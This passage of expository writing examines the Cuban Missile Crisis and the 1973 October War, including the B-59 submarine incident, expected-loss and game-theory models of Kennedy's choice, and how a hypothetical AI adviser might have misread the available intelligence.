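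By 27 October an American carrier group had surrounded B-59. Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, described the next few hours in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The charges exploded right beside the hull, and to the men inside it felt like sitting in a metal barrel while someone hit it with a sledgehammer. The batteries were nearly flat and only the emergency lights worked. It was 45 to 50°C in most compartments and up to 60°C in the engine compartment. Carbon dioxide had reached a dangerous level, and men on duty fainted one after another.

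After about four hours a stronger explosion shook the boat. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow. In Orlov's account he became furious, shouted that war might already have begun, and ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to make it ready. He then calmed down, consulted Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and Ivan Maslennikov, the deputy political officer, and decided to surface.

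In a 2012 interview published by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced. By his account, Savitsky climbed to the conning tower, met American searchlights and gunfire, and concluded that he was under attack. He called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

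Arkhipov spoke publicly about that night only once, at a Moscow conference in 1997. He recalled that aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the tower and fired cannon past the submarine. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he says the captain might instinctively have ordered an emergency dive, and once the submarine was under water nobody would have asked whether the plane had been firing at it or around it. But the searchlights had briefly blinded the captain, and when he could see again it was clear that the shots were going past.

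Arkhipov did not mention any part he had played. He used the word "nuclear" only when quoting the headline of the 1995 newspaper article that first revealed the incident. He regarded that article as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive to play down the danger. The commanders' draft report of December 1962, which he probably wrote, leaves out the incident.

Orlov and Ketov agree that Savitsky wanted the torpedo ready, but disagree about whether the boat was submerged at the time and whether the torpedo officer ever got the order. Neither man saw what happened on the tower, and Ketov was not aboard. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. Orlov thought an accident, with exhausted men handling failing equipment, was a greater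 danger than a deliberate launch.

Savitsky probably called for the weapon while under extreme strain, and Arkhipov probably helped to calm him, but nobody can say how close Savitsky came to firing. The testimony does not support the stronger claim that Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, made to reporters when Orlov told his story in Havana in October 2002, that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world". Nor does it support the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*, which reported that only Arkhipov's intervention had stopped an attack.

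Other Soviet submarines besides B-59 could have started a nuclear exchange. On B-130 the captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo tubes, including the one with the nuclear weapon, but he later told his subordinates that he had no intention of using it. B-75 carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships with any weapons if the Americans attacked them. The Soviet navy recalled it after Kennedy announced the blockade. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded that poor communications and faulty equipment might more than once have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons. American carriers had nuclear depth charges aboard, and Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons.

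### How the hidden facts change the advice

The warheads in Cuba made an attack more dangerous than Kennedy's advisers knew, and the torpedoes did the same for the blockade. A calculation of expected loss shows how these facts favor opposite choices. It multiplies the harm from each bad outcome by its probability and adds up the results. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Let nuclear war cost 1,000, and let missiles left in Cuba cost 50. Assume that a strike is certain to remove the missiles, while a blockade has a 40 per cent chance of leaving them there. If *s* is the probability that a strike leads to nuclear war and *b* is the probability that a blockade does, then:

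- expected loss from a strike = 1,000*s*
- expected loss from a blockade = 1,000*b* + (0.4 × 50) = 1,000*b* + 20

The strike has the lower expected loss only if it adds less than 2 percentage points to the risk of war (*s* − *b* < 20 / 1,000 = 0.02).

Suppose an adviser who knows none of the hidden facts puts the risk of war at 3 per cent for a strike and 2 per cent for a blockade. The strike adds only 1 point of risk, so the adviser recommends it. The adviser then allows for a 30 per cent chance that Soviet troops have tactical warheads they can use, and a 20 per cent chance that, if they have them, a strike leads to general war. Multiplying the two adds 6 points, which raises the risk of the strike to 9 per cent, so the adviser recommends the blockade instead.

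The submarines add risk on the other side:

| What the adviser allows for | War risk, strike | War risk, blockade | Loss, strike | Loss, blockade | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden facts | 3% | 2% | 30 | 40 | Strike |
| Tactical warheads only | 9% | 2% | 90 | 40 | Blockade |
| Submarines only, adding 3 points | 3% | 5% | 30 | 70 | Strike |
| Warheads, and submarines adding 3 points | 9% | 5% | 90 | 70 | Blockade |
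| Warheads, and submarines adding 6 points | 9% | 8% | 90 | 100 | Strike |

With the warheads included, the two options are equal when the blockade's risk is 7 per cent, because 70 + 20 = 90. Above that, the advice is again to strike. Learning one more true fact can make the advice worse. For example, an adviser who had learned about the torpedoes but not the warheads would have recommended a strike with more confidence than one who knew about neither.

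The example attributes the whole submarine risk to the blockade, which overstates the blockade's danger. The Navy was tracking the submarines while it prepared for a possible invasion, so B-59 would still have been at sea among American destroyers if Kennedy had ordered a strike. Only the danger that the blockade added beyond that shared risk should count against it.

The 6 points for the warheads need a similar correction. The National Security Archive explains that these were battlefield weapons for use against a landing. An air strike with no invasion afterwards would therefore carry less than the full 6 points, but the Joint Chiefs wanted an invasion to follow.

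Choosing the blockade also leaves the strike available for later. If the blockade fails, the adviser has to compare a strike with leaving the missiles in place, which carries a loss of 50. The strike is better if there are no warheads, with a loss of 30, but much worse if there are, with a loss of 90. The Joint Chiefs faced a similar choice on 27 October and recommended a strike, so not knowing about the warheads could have been as dangerous then as it was a week earlier.

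The adviser's recommendation depends on its values as well as its probabilities. Suppose it had learned from American doctrine, as O'Hanlon expects, that Soviet missiles in Cuba were intolerable, and set the loss from them at 200 instead of 50. The blockade's expected loss, even with no submarine risk, would rise to 20 + 80 = 100. The adviser would then recommend a strike even after accounting for the tactical warheads.

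Some hidden facts made the blockade safer than it looked. ExComm expected a confrontation at sea on 24 October, but Dobbs found that Khrushchev had turned back the ships carrying missiles more than a day earlier. The National Security Archive says some of these ships turned back on 25 October, but in either case Khrushchev did not want to force his way through. Other dangers had little to do with the choice between the two options. On 27 October an American U-2 strayed over the Soviet Far East for 90 minutes, which Dobbs considers much more dangerous than the famous confrontation at sea.

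### What better intelligence could have found

Better sensors or faster analysis would have revealed some of these facts. The launchers were the easiest to find. American aircraft photographed Luna launchers as early as 25 October, and analysts knew that the Luna could carry a nuclear warhead. They also saw FKR cruise missiles but mistook them for the Sopka, a coastal-defence missile with a conventional warhead. A careful analyst, or a program that compared the photographs with good images of both missiles, might have caught that mistake. The Americans would then have known that the Soviets had a missile able to strike Guantanamo with a nuclear warhead, but not that the warheads had arrived.

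The warheads were much harder to find, and American intelligence never located the bunkers that held them. Mikoyan told Castro that even inspectors on the ground would find it practically impossible to locate the warheads. He was trying to placate an angry ally, but the warheads left Cuba unnoticed, which suggests he was not exaggerating much.

More photographs probably wouldn't have corrected the troop estimate, because American aircraft had already been photographing the island daily for months when McCone gave his figure of 22,000. His analysts had relied partly on tables of organisation, which list how many soldiers a Soviet unit should have. An AI using the same tables and the same list of units would have made much the same error.

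The Americans already had excellent sensors at sea. They had been intercepting the submarines' very short radio transmissions since 27 September, and underwater microphones helped track them. One naval intelligence officer recalled that his office had put the number heading for Cuba at "more than three and less than five". None of this could show whether a torpedo carried a nuclear warhead, and Heitchue accepts that the Americans may not have been able to know. Better tracking might have made things worse by bringing the destroyers to B-59 sooner and keeping them there longer.

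The rules for using the weapons existed in an unsigned draft, secret cables and conversations between Soviet officers. Only a spy or a broken code could have exposed them, and even those methods could not have revealed Savitsky's state of mind.

By contrast, an adviser in Washington could have looked into the danger of the signalling charges. When McNamara described the procedure to ExComm on 24 October, Robert Kennedy noted that those few minutes were "the time of greatest worry to the President". The president asked whether they could avoid having their first exchange with a Russian submarine. A useful adviser might have asked whether any submarine was known to have received the procedure, and how a practice charge sounded from inside the hull. John Peterson, who had helped to drop the charges on B-59, acknowledged in 2002 that they might have sounded very different to the men below. If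 Savitsky had known that the charges were a signal, he would have had much less reason to think that war had begun, so a confirmed message to him would have helped more than another sensor.

### Allowing for warheads nobody had seen

An adviser could have allowed for the tactical warheads without knowing they were in Cuba. American planners already allowed for unseen warheads on the medium-range missiles, but not on the Luna, even after they had photographs of its launchers. Nuclear use by local commanders was a familiar idea, because the United States had its own rules allowing commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with their superiors. The Pentagon had even considered nuclear use in Cuba, estimating 18,500 American casualties in an invasion and "heavy losses" if nuclear weapons were used, according to the title of another release listed by the National Security Archive.

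In the invented example, the strike's loss starts out only 10 units lower than the blockade's, a gap equal to 1 percentage point of war risk. If usable warheads would have a 20 per cent chance of leading to general war, the advice switches to the blockade once the chance that they exist passes 5 per cent. A photograph of a Luna launcher could reasonably have persuaded an adviser that the chance was higher, but the photograph dates from 25 October, five days after Kennedy chose the blockade. A language model that warns about Luna warheads in a replay set on 20 October is probably drawing on what Gribkov revealed in 1992.

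Precedent might have misled the adviser here, as it misled Kent's board in September. Since about 1958, the Soviet Union had been supplying its East European allies with nuclear-capable missiles and aircraft but keeping control of the warheads. According to Kramer, secret agreements provided for Soviet warheads to arrive in Czechoslovakia only in an emergency. An adviser that had learned from such cases could have assumed that the Luna in Cuba had no warheads either. The fact that Soviet troops rather than Cubans operated it was a better clue.

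The adviser also has to allow for unseen weapons under both options. If it adds the same amount of risk to the strike and the blockade, the difference between them stays at 1 point and it still prefers the strike. To prefer the blockade, it needs a reason to think that hidden weapons on the island were more dangerous than hidden weapons at sea. One such reason is that an invasion would have sent thousands of Americans directly against Soviet troops, whereas the Navy had orders to make the submarines surface without attacking them. An adviser could have made that argument in October 1962, without knowing how the crisis ended.

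Heitchue reports that some observers think American ignorance of the warheads helped to settle the crisis. Kennedy could promise not to invade because he thought that removing the missiles would leave no nuclear weapons in Cuba. If the adviser had gone further and proved that nearly 100 more warheads were there, with over 40,000 Soviet troops around them, Kennedy would have had a stronger reason not to invade but a much harder time defending the promise at home.

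## Early computer and game-theory models of Kennedy's decision

Comparing the expected losses from a strike and a blockade is a small model of Kennedy's decision. Researchers have been building larger ones since at least 1970. Some wrote computer programs that imitated the president's reasoning, and others described the crisis as a game in which Washington and Moscow each choose between a few moves. Most of these models end as the real crisis did, but this is weaker evidence that they work because their builders already knew the outcome.

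### Programs that imitated the president's reasoning

Robert B. Smith published his simulation in the journal *Simulation & Games* in 1970, when the White House recordings were still secret. His sources included *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy's memoir of the crisis, and a 1969 article by the political scientist Graham Allison. He also cited a computer simulation of election campaigns and a theory of informal social influence that he had helped write, which suggests he was interested in how advisers sway a president. The memoir was a risky source because Robert Kennedy had argued for the blockade, and a program that relied on his recollections would tend to make it look like the reasonable choice.

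Stuart Thorson and Donald Sylvan's *Counterfactuals and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982) used a computer program to model Kennedy's decision. *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (Mallery, 1988), a review of artificial intelligence in the study of foreign policy, describes how the program worked. The user typed in short sentences, each reporting either a Soviet action or a new piece of advice. A set of 63 if-then rules represented Kennedy's beliefs about cause and effect in international affairs. The program interpreted each sentence using these rules and the current situation, and assigned a plausibility to each belief and option. It then searched for and output an option that would move the situation towards an acceptable one.

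The search stopped at the first acceptable option instead of comparing them all. The economist Herbert Simon called this satisficing, and it fairly describes how busy people choose. But the order of the options can then settle the choice. On 16 October ExComm talked mostly about air strikes, and McNamara raised a blockade only in the evening. If a program took the options in that order and found a strike acceptable, it would never reach the blockade. Thorson and a co-author regarded this dependence on order as a weakness.

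Once the program had reproduced the early stages of the crisis, Thorson and Sylvan reran it with different levels of Soviet risk aversion and different Soviet responses. Mallery lists these changes but not the choices that resulted. The reruns test whether the program's choice depends on its assumptions about the Soviets. If it still picks a blockade when its rules treat the Soviets as reckless, the choice does not depend on assuming they are cautious.

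Stephen Majeski and David Sylvan built a program, ROSTOW, that imitated an adviser instead of a president. It simulated the advice of Walt Rostow, McGeorge Bundy's deputy, at about a dozen stages of the Kennedy administration's decision in late 1961 to send more American advisers to Vietnam. Some of its rules described how officials generally behave, and others described how Rostow read a situation. Kennedy's views constrained what the simulated Rostow could recommend.

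ROSTOW had to match a dozen recommendations, which is harder than matching a single choice. But a critic whom Mallery cites found that its supposedly general rules had become mixed up with the details of the Vietnam case. Such a program might imitate Rostow in 1961 very well but give no useful advice about Cuba a year later.

### Two games with the same ending

Game theory needs much less detail. The modeller lists each side's possible moves, ranks the outcomes for each side, and works out which outcomes rational players could settle on. *A Game-Theoretic History of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Zagare, 2014) surveys half a century of such accounts. In two of them, one by Nigel Howard and one by Steven Brams, the United States can blockade Cuba or bomb the missile sites, and the Soviet Union can withdraw the missiles or keep them. Both men treat the actual outcome, a blockade followed by a withdrawal,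 as a compromise. In the table, 4 is a side's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

| American move | Soviet move | Howard's ranks (US, Soviet) | Brams's ranks (US, Soviet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | Withdraw | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Blockade | Keep | 2, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Air strike | Withdraw | 4, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Air strike | Keep | 1, 1 | 4, 1 |

Howard and Brams disagree most about an air strike on missiles that the Soviets refuse to withdraw. Howard assumes it means all-out war, the worst outcome for both sides, while Brams ranks it as the best outcome for the United States. ExComm spent days arguing about the consequences of a strike, so readers might expect the two games to end differently.

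An outcome is usually considered stable if it is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own move. The compromise fails this test in both games. In Howard's, the United States would gain by bombing once the Soviets had decided to withdraw, because that outcome is worth 4 to it and the compromise only 3. In Brams's, the Soviets would gain by keeping the missiles. Each theorist used a different idea of stability to reach the compromise.

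Howard let each side base its plan on what it expected of the other. Suppose the Soviets plan to withdraw if the Americans blockade and to keep the missiles if the Americans bomb. The Americans plan to blockade if that is the Soviet plan and to bomb if the Soviets have any other plan. With these two plans, the compromise of blockade and withdrawal is stable. If the Soviets switch to another plan, they face an air strike and their rank falls from 3 to 2 or 1. If the Americans bomb anyway, the Soviets keep the missiles and the American rank falls from 3 to 1.

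John Harsanyi, another game theorist, objected that no rational player would adopt the American plan. If the Soviets mean to keep the missiles whatever happens, bombing gives the United States a rank of 1 and a blockade gives it a better rank of 2, so a rational president would not bomb. The Soviets can foresee this, so they keep the missiles and win. Howard replied that only a "sucker" would plan so timidly, and he refused to single out one stable outcome as the solution. His theory therefore allows an American victory, a Soviet victory or a compromise, so Kennedy could not have learned much from it. It rules out only war, the outcome he feared most, because the Soviets can always avoid their worst rank by withdrawing.

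Brams let the two sides keep moving and look ahead. Suppose that after agreeing to withdraw, the Soviets changed their minds and kept the missiles. The United States would answer with an air strike. The Soviets would then withdraw, improving their outcome from 1 to 2, and the Americans would return to the blockade, improving theirs from 2 to 3. These moves lead back to the compromise, so the Soviets have no reason to begin them. The argument is sensible as reasoning about threats but much less convincing as a sequence of events, because a president who has bombed Soviet troops cannot undo the bombing by returning to a blockade.

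Brams also begins his analysis on 22 October, when Kennedy announced the blockade. Zagare points out that Brams's theory therefore cannot explain why Kennedy chose the blockade over a strike, the question an adviser had to answer on 18 October.

### Fitting the model to the known choice

Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel designed a method to run on a computer and applied it to the crisis as it stood before Kennedy's choice. In their model, the United States could launch an air strike, impose a blockade, do both or do neither, and the Soviets could withdraw the missiles, keep them or escalate. Fraser and Hipel ranked the twelve possible outcomes for each side. They started from the situation on 15 October, when the missiles were in Cuba and the United States was doing nothing about them. According to the rankings, the Americans could improve on this in three ways, of which a blockade was the best,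 and the best Soviet reply was to withdraw. The method thus reproduces both Kennedy's choice and Khrushchev's.

Fraser and Hipel's model produces the blockade because of one ranking. In the American ranking of twelve outcomes, they placed a blockade fifth and an air strike sixth for the case in which the Soviets keep the missiles. Swapping only those two changes the model's result to an air strike. The Soviets still withdraw, because their ranking places giving up the missiles after a strike above keeping them. Zagare thinks the rankings are not unreasonable, but he notes that Fraser and Hipel gave no detailed justification for them. If General Taylor, who still wanted a strike on 20 October, had entered his own ranking, the result would have been a strike.

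Many models share this weakness. If a builder adjusts the rules or the rankings until the output matches Kennedy's choice, the match doesn't test the model, because the builder would have kept adjusting after a mismatch. Mallery warns against adding rules with no basis in theory or evidence just to make a single case work. Zagare similarly criticizes R. Harrison Wagner for inferring the two leaders' preferences and beliefs from what they did. Zagare writes that models that start from the facts "cannot but fail to explain those facts".

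Some of the factual assumptions also turned out to be wrong. Wagner believed that the Soviets had never put their bombers on alert, but by 26 October their armed forces were on full alert. The accepted account of how the crisis ended has changed too. Thomas Schelling, the first game theorist to write about the crisis, treated it in 1966 as a competition in taking risks. He argued that Kennedy won because the blockade raised the danger of a war that nobody had chosen. The danger was real, as the events aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 showed. But Kennedy had asked whether the Navy could avoid a clash with a submarine, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that he was deliberately raising the risk.

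Schelling's account suited the public story of an American victory. Historians now mostly regard the settlement as a compromise, since Kennedy made concessions too. Robert Powell later turned Schelling's idea into a mathematical model in which a crisis can end only in victory for one side or in disaster. Anyone who had fitted such a model to the ending that Americans believed in during the 1960s would have found a good match, but with a mistaken account of how the crisis ended.

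Human players create a similar difficulty, because a player who recognises the crisis can act out what he remembers of it. Charles and Margaret Hermann tried to prevent this in *An Attempt to Simulate the Outbreak of World War I* (1967) by disguising the historical facts. They also looked for players whose personalities resembled those of the 1914 leaders they would play. If a player sees through such a disguise, a decision that matches history is poor evidence about how leaders decide. Experimenters therefore have to find out afterwards what the players recognised, and researchers who test language models on disguised history face the same problem.

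Modelers can reduce the fitting by building a general model of crises before applying it to 1962. Zagare does this with a game he developed with Marc Kilgour, in which a challenger can upset the existing situation and a defender can give in, respond in kind or escalate. In the version that fits 1962, the defender responds in kind only if it strongly believes that escalation would lead to all-out war. Zagare infers this belief from Kennedy's reported estimate that the risk of war was "somewhere between one out of three and even".

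Zagare claims that his explanation follows from the general model and was not made up after the event. A general model does leave less room for adjustment, and this one answers all three questions he sets: why the Soviets sent the missiles, why the Americans responded with restraint and why the crisis ended in a compromise. But the game has more than one kind of stable outcome, and Zagare knew how the crisis had ended when he matched one to it. Applying the game to a crisis whose outcome he did not know would be a much harder test.

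### Changing one belief at a time

Thorson and Sylvan's reruns suggest a better defence of these models. Even if a program reproduces Kennedy's choice only because its builders made it do so, changing one belief at a time still shows which beliefs the choice depends on. For example, swapping the two ranks in Fraser and Hipel's model shows that the blockade depends on a single comparison with an air strike. Advisers who disagree about that comparison can then argue about it openly. Kennedy could have used this kind of help in October 1962 without trusting the program's recommendation.

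A rerun shows what the program's choice depended on, but Kennedy's choice may have depended on something else. A model can reach the historical result through factors that did not produce it in reality, which Mallery calls the equifinality problem. For example, two programs might both choose the blockade on 20 October, one because a strike would miss some of the missiles and the other because a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor. If the user then enters a report that a strike is certain to destroy every missile, the first program switches to a strike and the second keeps the blockade. Kennedy's decision cannot be rerun with that report, so nobody can check which program correctly predicts what he would have done.

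Mallery suggests applying a model to many cases, since one that reaches the right answer through the wrong reasoning should eventually get a case wrong. This is sound advice, but it is of little help with a program written only for October 1962. He also points out that a counterfactual run may leave out learning. A real president who discovered that the Soviets were more reckless than he had thought might have asked for a new option, but the program had no way to do this.

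Sylvan and Thorson (1992) later argued, in *Ontologies, Problem Representation, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that concentrating on options may hide the most important influences on a decision, including how the people making it represent the problem. Their newer model dealt with the debate over whether the Soviet missiles in Cuba were offensive. An adviser who thinks the missiles are there to protect Castro has less reason to favour a strike than one who thinks they are there to threaten American cities. The two may favour different responses before anyone lists the options, and a program that starts with the list omits that stage.

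## October 1973: a missed attack and a nuclear alert

How people frame a problem can determine their answer before they consider any options. In October 1973 Israeli intelligence officers saw Egyptian and Syrian forces gathering and treated the question as one of military strength. They reasoned that neither country could win a war, so neither would start one. The warning signs were real and officials discounted them, so an adviser that only urged calm would have reinforced their mistake. This makes 1973 a useful contrast to 1962, where the main worry is that an adviser might push a leader into attacking. Less than three weeks later American officials had to judge whether a Soviet threat to intervene was real, and they put their nuclear forces on alert in case it was.

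### The signs that Israel discounted

At 2 p.m. on 6 October, 100,000 Egyptian troops with 1,000 tanks attacked Israeli forces on the east bank of the Suez Canal. In the north, 35,000 Syrian troops with 800 tanks broke through on the Golan Heights. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, explains why the attacks surprised Israel. Israel's military intelligence service, AMAN, assumed that the country's strength would deter its neighbours, and played down the chance of war before 1975, when Egypt and Syria would have better air forces.

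But Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, did not need to win. Diplomacy over the land that Israel had captured in 1967 had stalled, and he wanted a limited war that would force the United States to intervene and get negotiations moving. In October 1972 he had made the basic decision to go to war. Soviet leaders misjudged him too. Sure that the Arabs would lose, they called the attack a "gross miscalculation". Egypt had already fought a long, low-level war in the Sinai against a stronger Israel after 1967, which was a reason to doubt that Israel's strength would deter it.

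An earlier scare came in early May, when staff at the US National Security Council noted that Arab states were moving anti-aircraft missiles and bombers and putting their air forces on higher alert. The staff could not tell whether the states were preparing for war or trying to apply pressure, and concluded that Sadat would not attack within six weeks. At the end of the month, a State Department analyst put the chance of major fighting between Egypt and Israel within six months at better than 50 per cent. Both forecasts were right, but anyone who checked only the six-week forecast that summer would have learned to take Arab preparations less seriously.

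The signs grew stronger in the autumn. In late September King Hussein of Jordan warned the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, that Syrian forces were moving into position to attack. On 4 October the Israelis found that the Soviets had begun evacuating the families of their advisers in Egypt and Syria. Aerial photographs showed more guns along the canal, and a high-level secret source warned of a possible joint attack. On 5 October AMAN still rated the probability of war as low. Meir wrote to Washington that day that Egypt and Syria were either expecting an Israeli attack or planning their own.

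On 6 October an Egyptian informant, who may have been a double agent, warned that the war would begin that day. Meir decided against striking first and ordered the mobilisation of 100,000 troops, which was disorganised and took several days. Kissinger was in New York for the UN General Assembly. An assistant secretary woke him with the news at 6 a.m., two hours before the attack.

American intelligence had done no better. One assessment on the eve of the war called the Syrian and Egyptian moves "coincidental", according to an official history by the U.S. Department of Defense. William Quandt, who handled the Middle East for the National Security Council, wrote on the morning of 6 October that the Soviet evacuation might mean Moscow had learned that war was coming, or that it had quarrelled with the Arabs. American intelligence thought a quarrel more plausible. But Sadat had told the Soviet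 ambassador on 3 October that war was imminent.

Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* summarises papers from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. An intern there correctly concluded in September that war was imminent, and her colleagues gradually came to agree. But the agency's rules did not allow it to issue finished assessments, and CIA analysts were sceptical when she briefed them on 4 October. An AI system at the agency that reached the same conclusion would have met the same obstacle.

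### What a system would have learned from earlier alarms

Suppose a data-driven adviser has records of three earlier build-ups, none of which led to war within a few weeks. If it simply counts, it puts the chance of war after the next build-up at zero, which is far too confident after three cases. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance as

(wars + 1) / (alarms + 2) = 1/5, or 20 per cent.

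The system could fairly call that a low probability, as AMAN did, but it could still be high enough to justify mobilising. Suppose mobilising brings a loss of 1 and being caught unprepared a loss of 10, both invented figures. If mobilising in time avoids the larger loss, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of war is above 10 per cent, so the system should recommend it here. But each further false alarm lowers the estimate. After nine, it is 1/11, or about 9 per cent, and the system would advise the government not to mobilise.

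The records may also be misleading. Sadat had decided on war months before the scare of May 1973, so some of the preparations that spring may have been real. A system that checked only whether war followed within six weeks would still count May as a false alarm. It would do the same if Israel mobilised and Egypt postponed its attack in response. Egypt and Syria had a deception plan that worked, and an enemy who knows how the system learns can also repeat exercises until they look routine.

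An AI system searching for a precedent for the evacuation of Soviet families would have found the summer of 1972, when Sadat expelled thousands of Soviet advisers. It might then have inferred another quarrel, as American intelligence did, instead of treating the evacuation as something new. The precedent fits badly, because the families were leaving Syria as well as Egypt while both countries massed troops. Soviet advance knowledge of a joint attack explains this more simply than a quarrel with two allies at once.

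Although that argument is easy to make now, an adviser could have made it on 5 October with the information Israel had, if it had looked for the best explanation of all the signs together. But if its designers had also given it AMAN's rule about air power, it would probably have found reasons to dismiss each sign separately. Kent's board made a similar mistake in September 1962, when it trusted a general belief about what the Soviets would risk.

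### The alert of 24 October

Israel soon recovered and crossed to the west bank of the canal. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a ceasefire, which the UN Security Council adopted on 22 October. On his way home from Moscow, Kissinger stopped in Israel and told Meir that Washington would not protest violently if her forces moved "during the night while I'm flying". That night, after the ceasefire had taken effect, Israel pushed large forces across the canal to encircle Egypt's Third Army. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, protested to President Nixon over the hotline. Sadat asked for American and Soviet troops to enforce the ceasefire, but Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador he would oppose sending them.

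Just before 10 p.m. on 24 October the ambassador telephoned Kissinger and dictated a letter from Brezhnev to Nixon. Brezhnev proposed that the two countries send troops to Egypt together. He wrote that if Nixon refused, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

Accounts differ on whether Nixon had any part in the reply. In his memoirs, which the Nixon Foundation (2014) quotes, he says he told his chief of staff that they needed action, "even the shock of a military alert". According to Burr, Nixon was overwhelmed by the Watergate scandal, did not see the letter until the next day and took no part in the discussion. Kissinger and the Washington Special Action Group, the committee that handled crises, made the decision. In a replay, advice addressed to the president may therefore go to the wrong person.

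The officials had the letter and knew that the Soviet airlift of supplies to Egypt had stopped. Kissinger feared that Moscow wanted the aircraft to carry troops. At 11:41 p.m. the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, ordered American forces to DEFCON III, which put nuclear-armed units at their highest peacetime readiness. The next level, DEFCON II, would have meant preparing them for imminent use. The group then learned that some East German units were on alert and that transport planes in Budapest were preparing to fly to Egypt. In response, it alerted the 82nd Airborne Division and moved aircraft carriers towards the eastern Mediterranean.

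Burr treats the reports from East Germany and Budapest as reasons for reinforcing the alert. A replay that supplied everything at 10 p.m. would therefore give the adviser a stronger case for an alert than the officials had when they decided on one.

American officials may also have had a report that a Soviet ship was carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt. The news agency JTA says American intelligence believed this, citing CIA briefings for Nixon that were declassified long after the crisis, and presents it as the trigger for the alert. If the officials had that report, Brezhnev's letter would have looked much more dangerous. The briefings are good evidence of what Washington suspected, but they don't prove what the ship was carrying.

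An information set for that night can change as governments release more records. In 2003 almost all the minutes of the crisis group were still secret. The State Department later used them for its official volume on the war, according to the Office of the Historian's *Sources for the Foreign Relations Series*. Kissinger's collection of his telephone transcripts is less reliable. His biographer Walter Isaacson found that on 12 October Kissinger had blamed "massive sabotage" by the Pentagon for Israel's predicament, but the phrase is missing from the version he published. A language model trained on that book would learn a smoother account of how the officials worked together.

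Officials with much the same information read the letter differently. Quandt (2023) writes that he attended most of the group's meetings and saw most of the intelligence reports. He thought the letter was a bluff, and later said "we wanted to teach him a lesson". Kissinger also called it a bluff when he spoke to a Chinese envoy the next afternoon. Years later he said he had not thought it was a bluff, but that this made no difference because the United States could not take the chance.

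Kissinger's argument holds only if an alert was the better choice whether or not the threat was real. An alert might have stopped Brezhnev if he meant to send troops, but if he was bluffing, it gained little and could have led him to raise his own forces' readiness. So the probability of a bluff did matter, unless the officials were confident that Moscow would not respond in kind. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment, told the history website Bunk that this was "probably the most dangerous moment" of the second half of the Cold War.

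### What Moscow intended

Victor Israelyan, a former Soviet insider, later recounted that Brezhnev himself had added the sentence about acting alone, hoping to frighten Washington into restraining Israel. By his account, no one in the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, intended to send forces or expected an American military reaction. Burr suggests that slow communications made matters worse. While Washington received reports that the front was quiet, Brezhnev believed the Israeli assault was continuing.

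Radchenko (2018), in *Stumbling Toward Armageddon*, likewise finds "bad crisis management" on the Soviet side where Americans had long seen aggression. Mosaic's *Newly Translated Documents Reveal the Extent of the Soviet Union's Escalation* (2018) gives a harsher reading, in which Brezhnev wanted to exploit Nixon's weakness over Watergate to secure an Arab victory. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a leader can exploit a rival's weakness without meaning to send troops, but they suggest different advice. Firmness makes sense against an opportunist, but convincing evidence from Washington that the fighting had stopped might have calmed a frightened leader with poor information.

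Moscow sent no troops, and the two governments avoided a clash. The outcome would have looked the same whether the alert had deterred an intervention or Moscow had been bluffing. An adviser that recommended the alert would therefore have seemed right on 26 October, and a system trained on the episode could have learned that nuclear alerts work. Israelyan's account suggests that the alert did not deter an intervention, but it is one participant's recollection.

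The two decisions also show how hard it is to correct an adviser after a failure. Suppose Washington had used a system that missed the attack on 6 October, and engineers had then adjusted it to give more weight to hostile signs. On 24 October the adjusted system would have received reports of a threatening letter, a halted airlift and perhaps a suspicious ship. It would have been more likely to predict a Soviet intervention, though according to Israelyan no one was planning one. Lowering the threshold for alarm would have helped only with the first decision, while better evidence about Soviet intentions would have helped with both.

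### Berkoff's test of AI support

Berkoff, then a US Army major, used these two crises as test cases in his thesis, which he completed in December 1997. He chose them because they were well documented, involved nuclear forces and lasted long enough for fatigue and stress to affect decisions. In each crisis he examined the choices of an individual, a small group and a large organisation.

| Level | 1962: what went wrong | 1973: what the thesis examines |
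|---|---|---|
| Individual | Kennedy decided at once that the missiles must go, perhaps out of anger at Khrushchev's deceit | Kissinger's nuclear alert and his delay in resupplying Israel |
| Group | ExComm set a doubtful deadline, did not pursue who controlled the missiles, and neglected plans for a wider war | The crisis group's part in the alert |
| Organisation | The Navy pursued departing submarines and kept its blockade line far from Cuba | The CIA and its failure to expect the attack |

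Berkoff criticises ExComm for adopting a two-week deadline with little discussion on 16 October, after its members heard that the missiles might be ready in six hours or in two weeks. McNamara worried that a local Soviet commander might fire a missile on his own initiative, but nobody pressed him on it. McNamara did not ask how to limit a war with the Soviet Union until 27 October, when American forces were already on high alert. Berkoff blames group pressure, the small number of people involved and oversimplified CIA summaries. He still thinks ExComm served Kennedy well overall, and he praises the president for slowing the crisis down.

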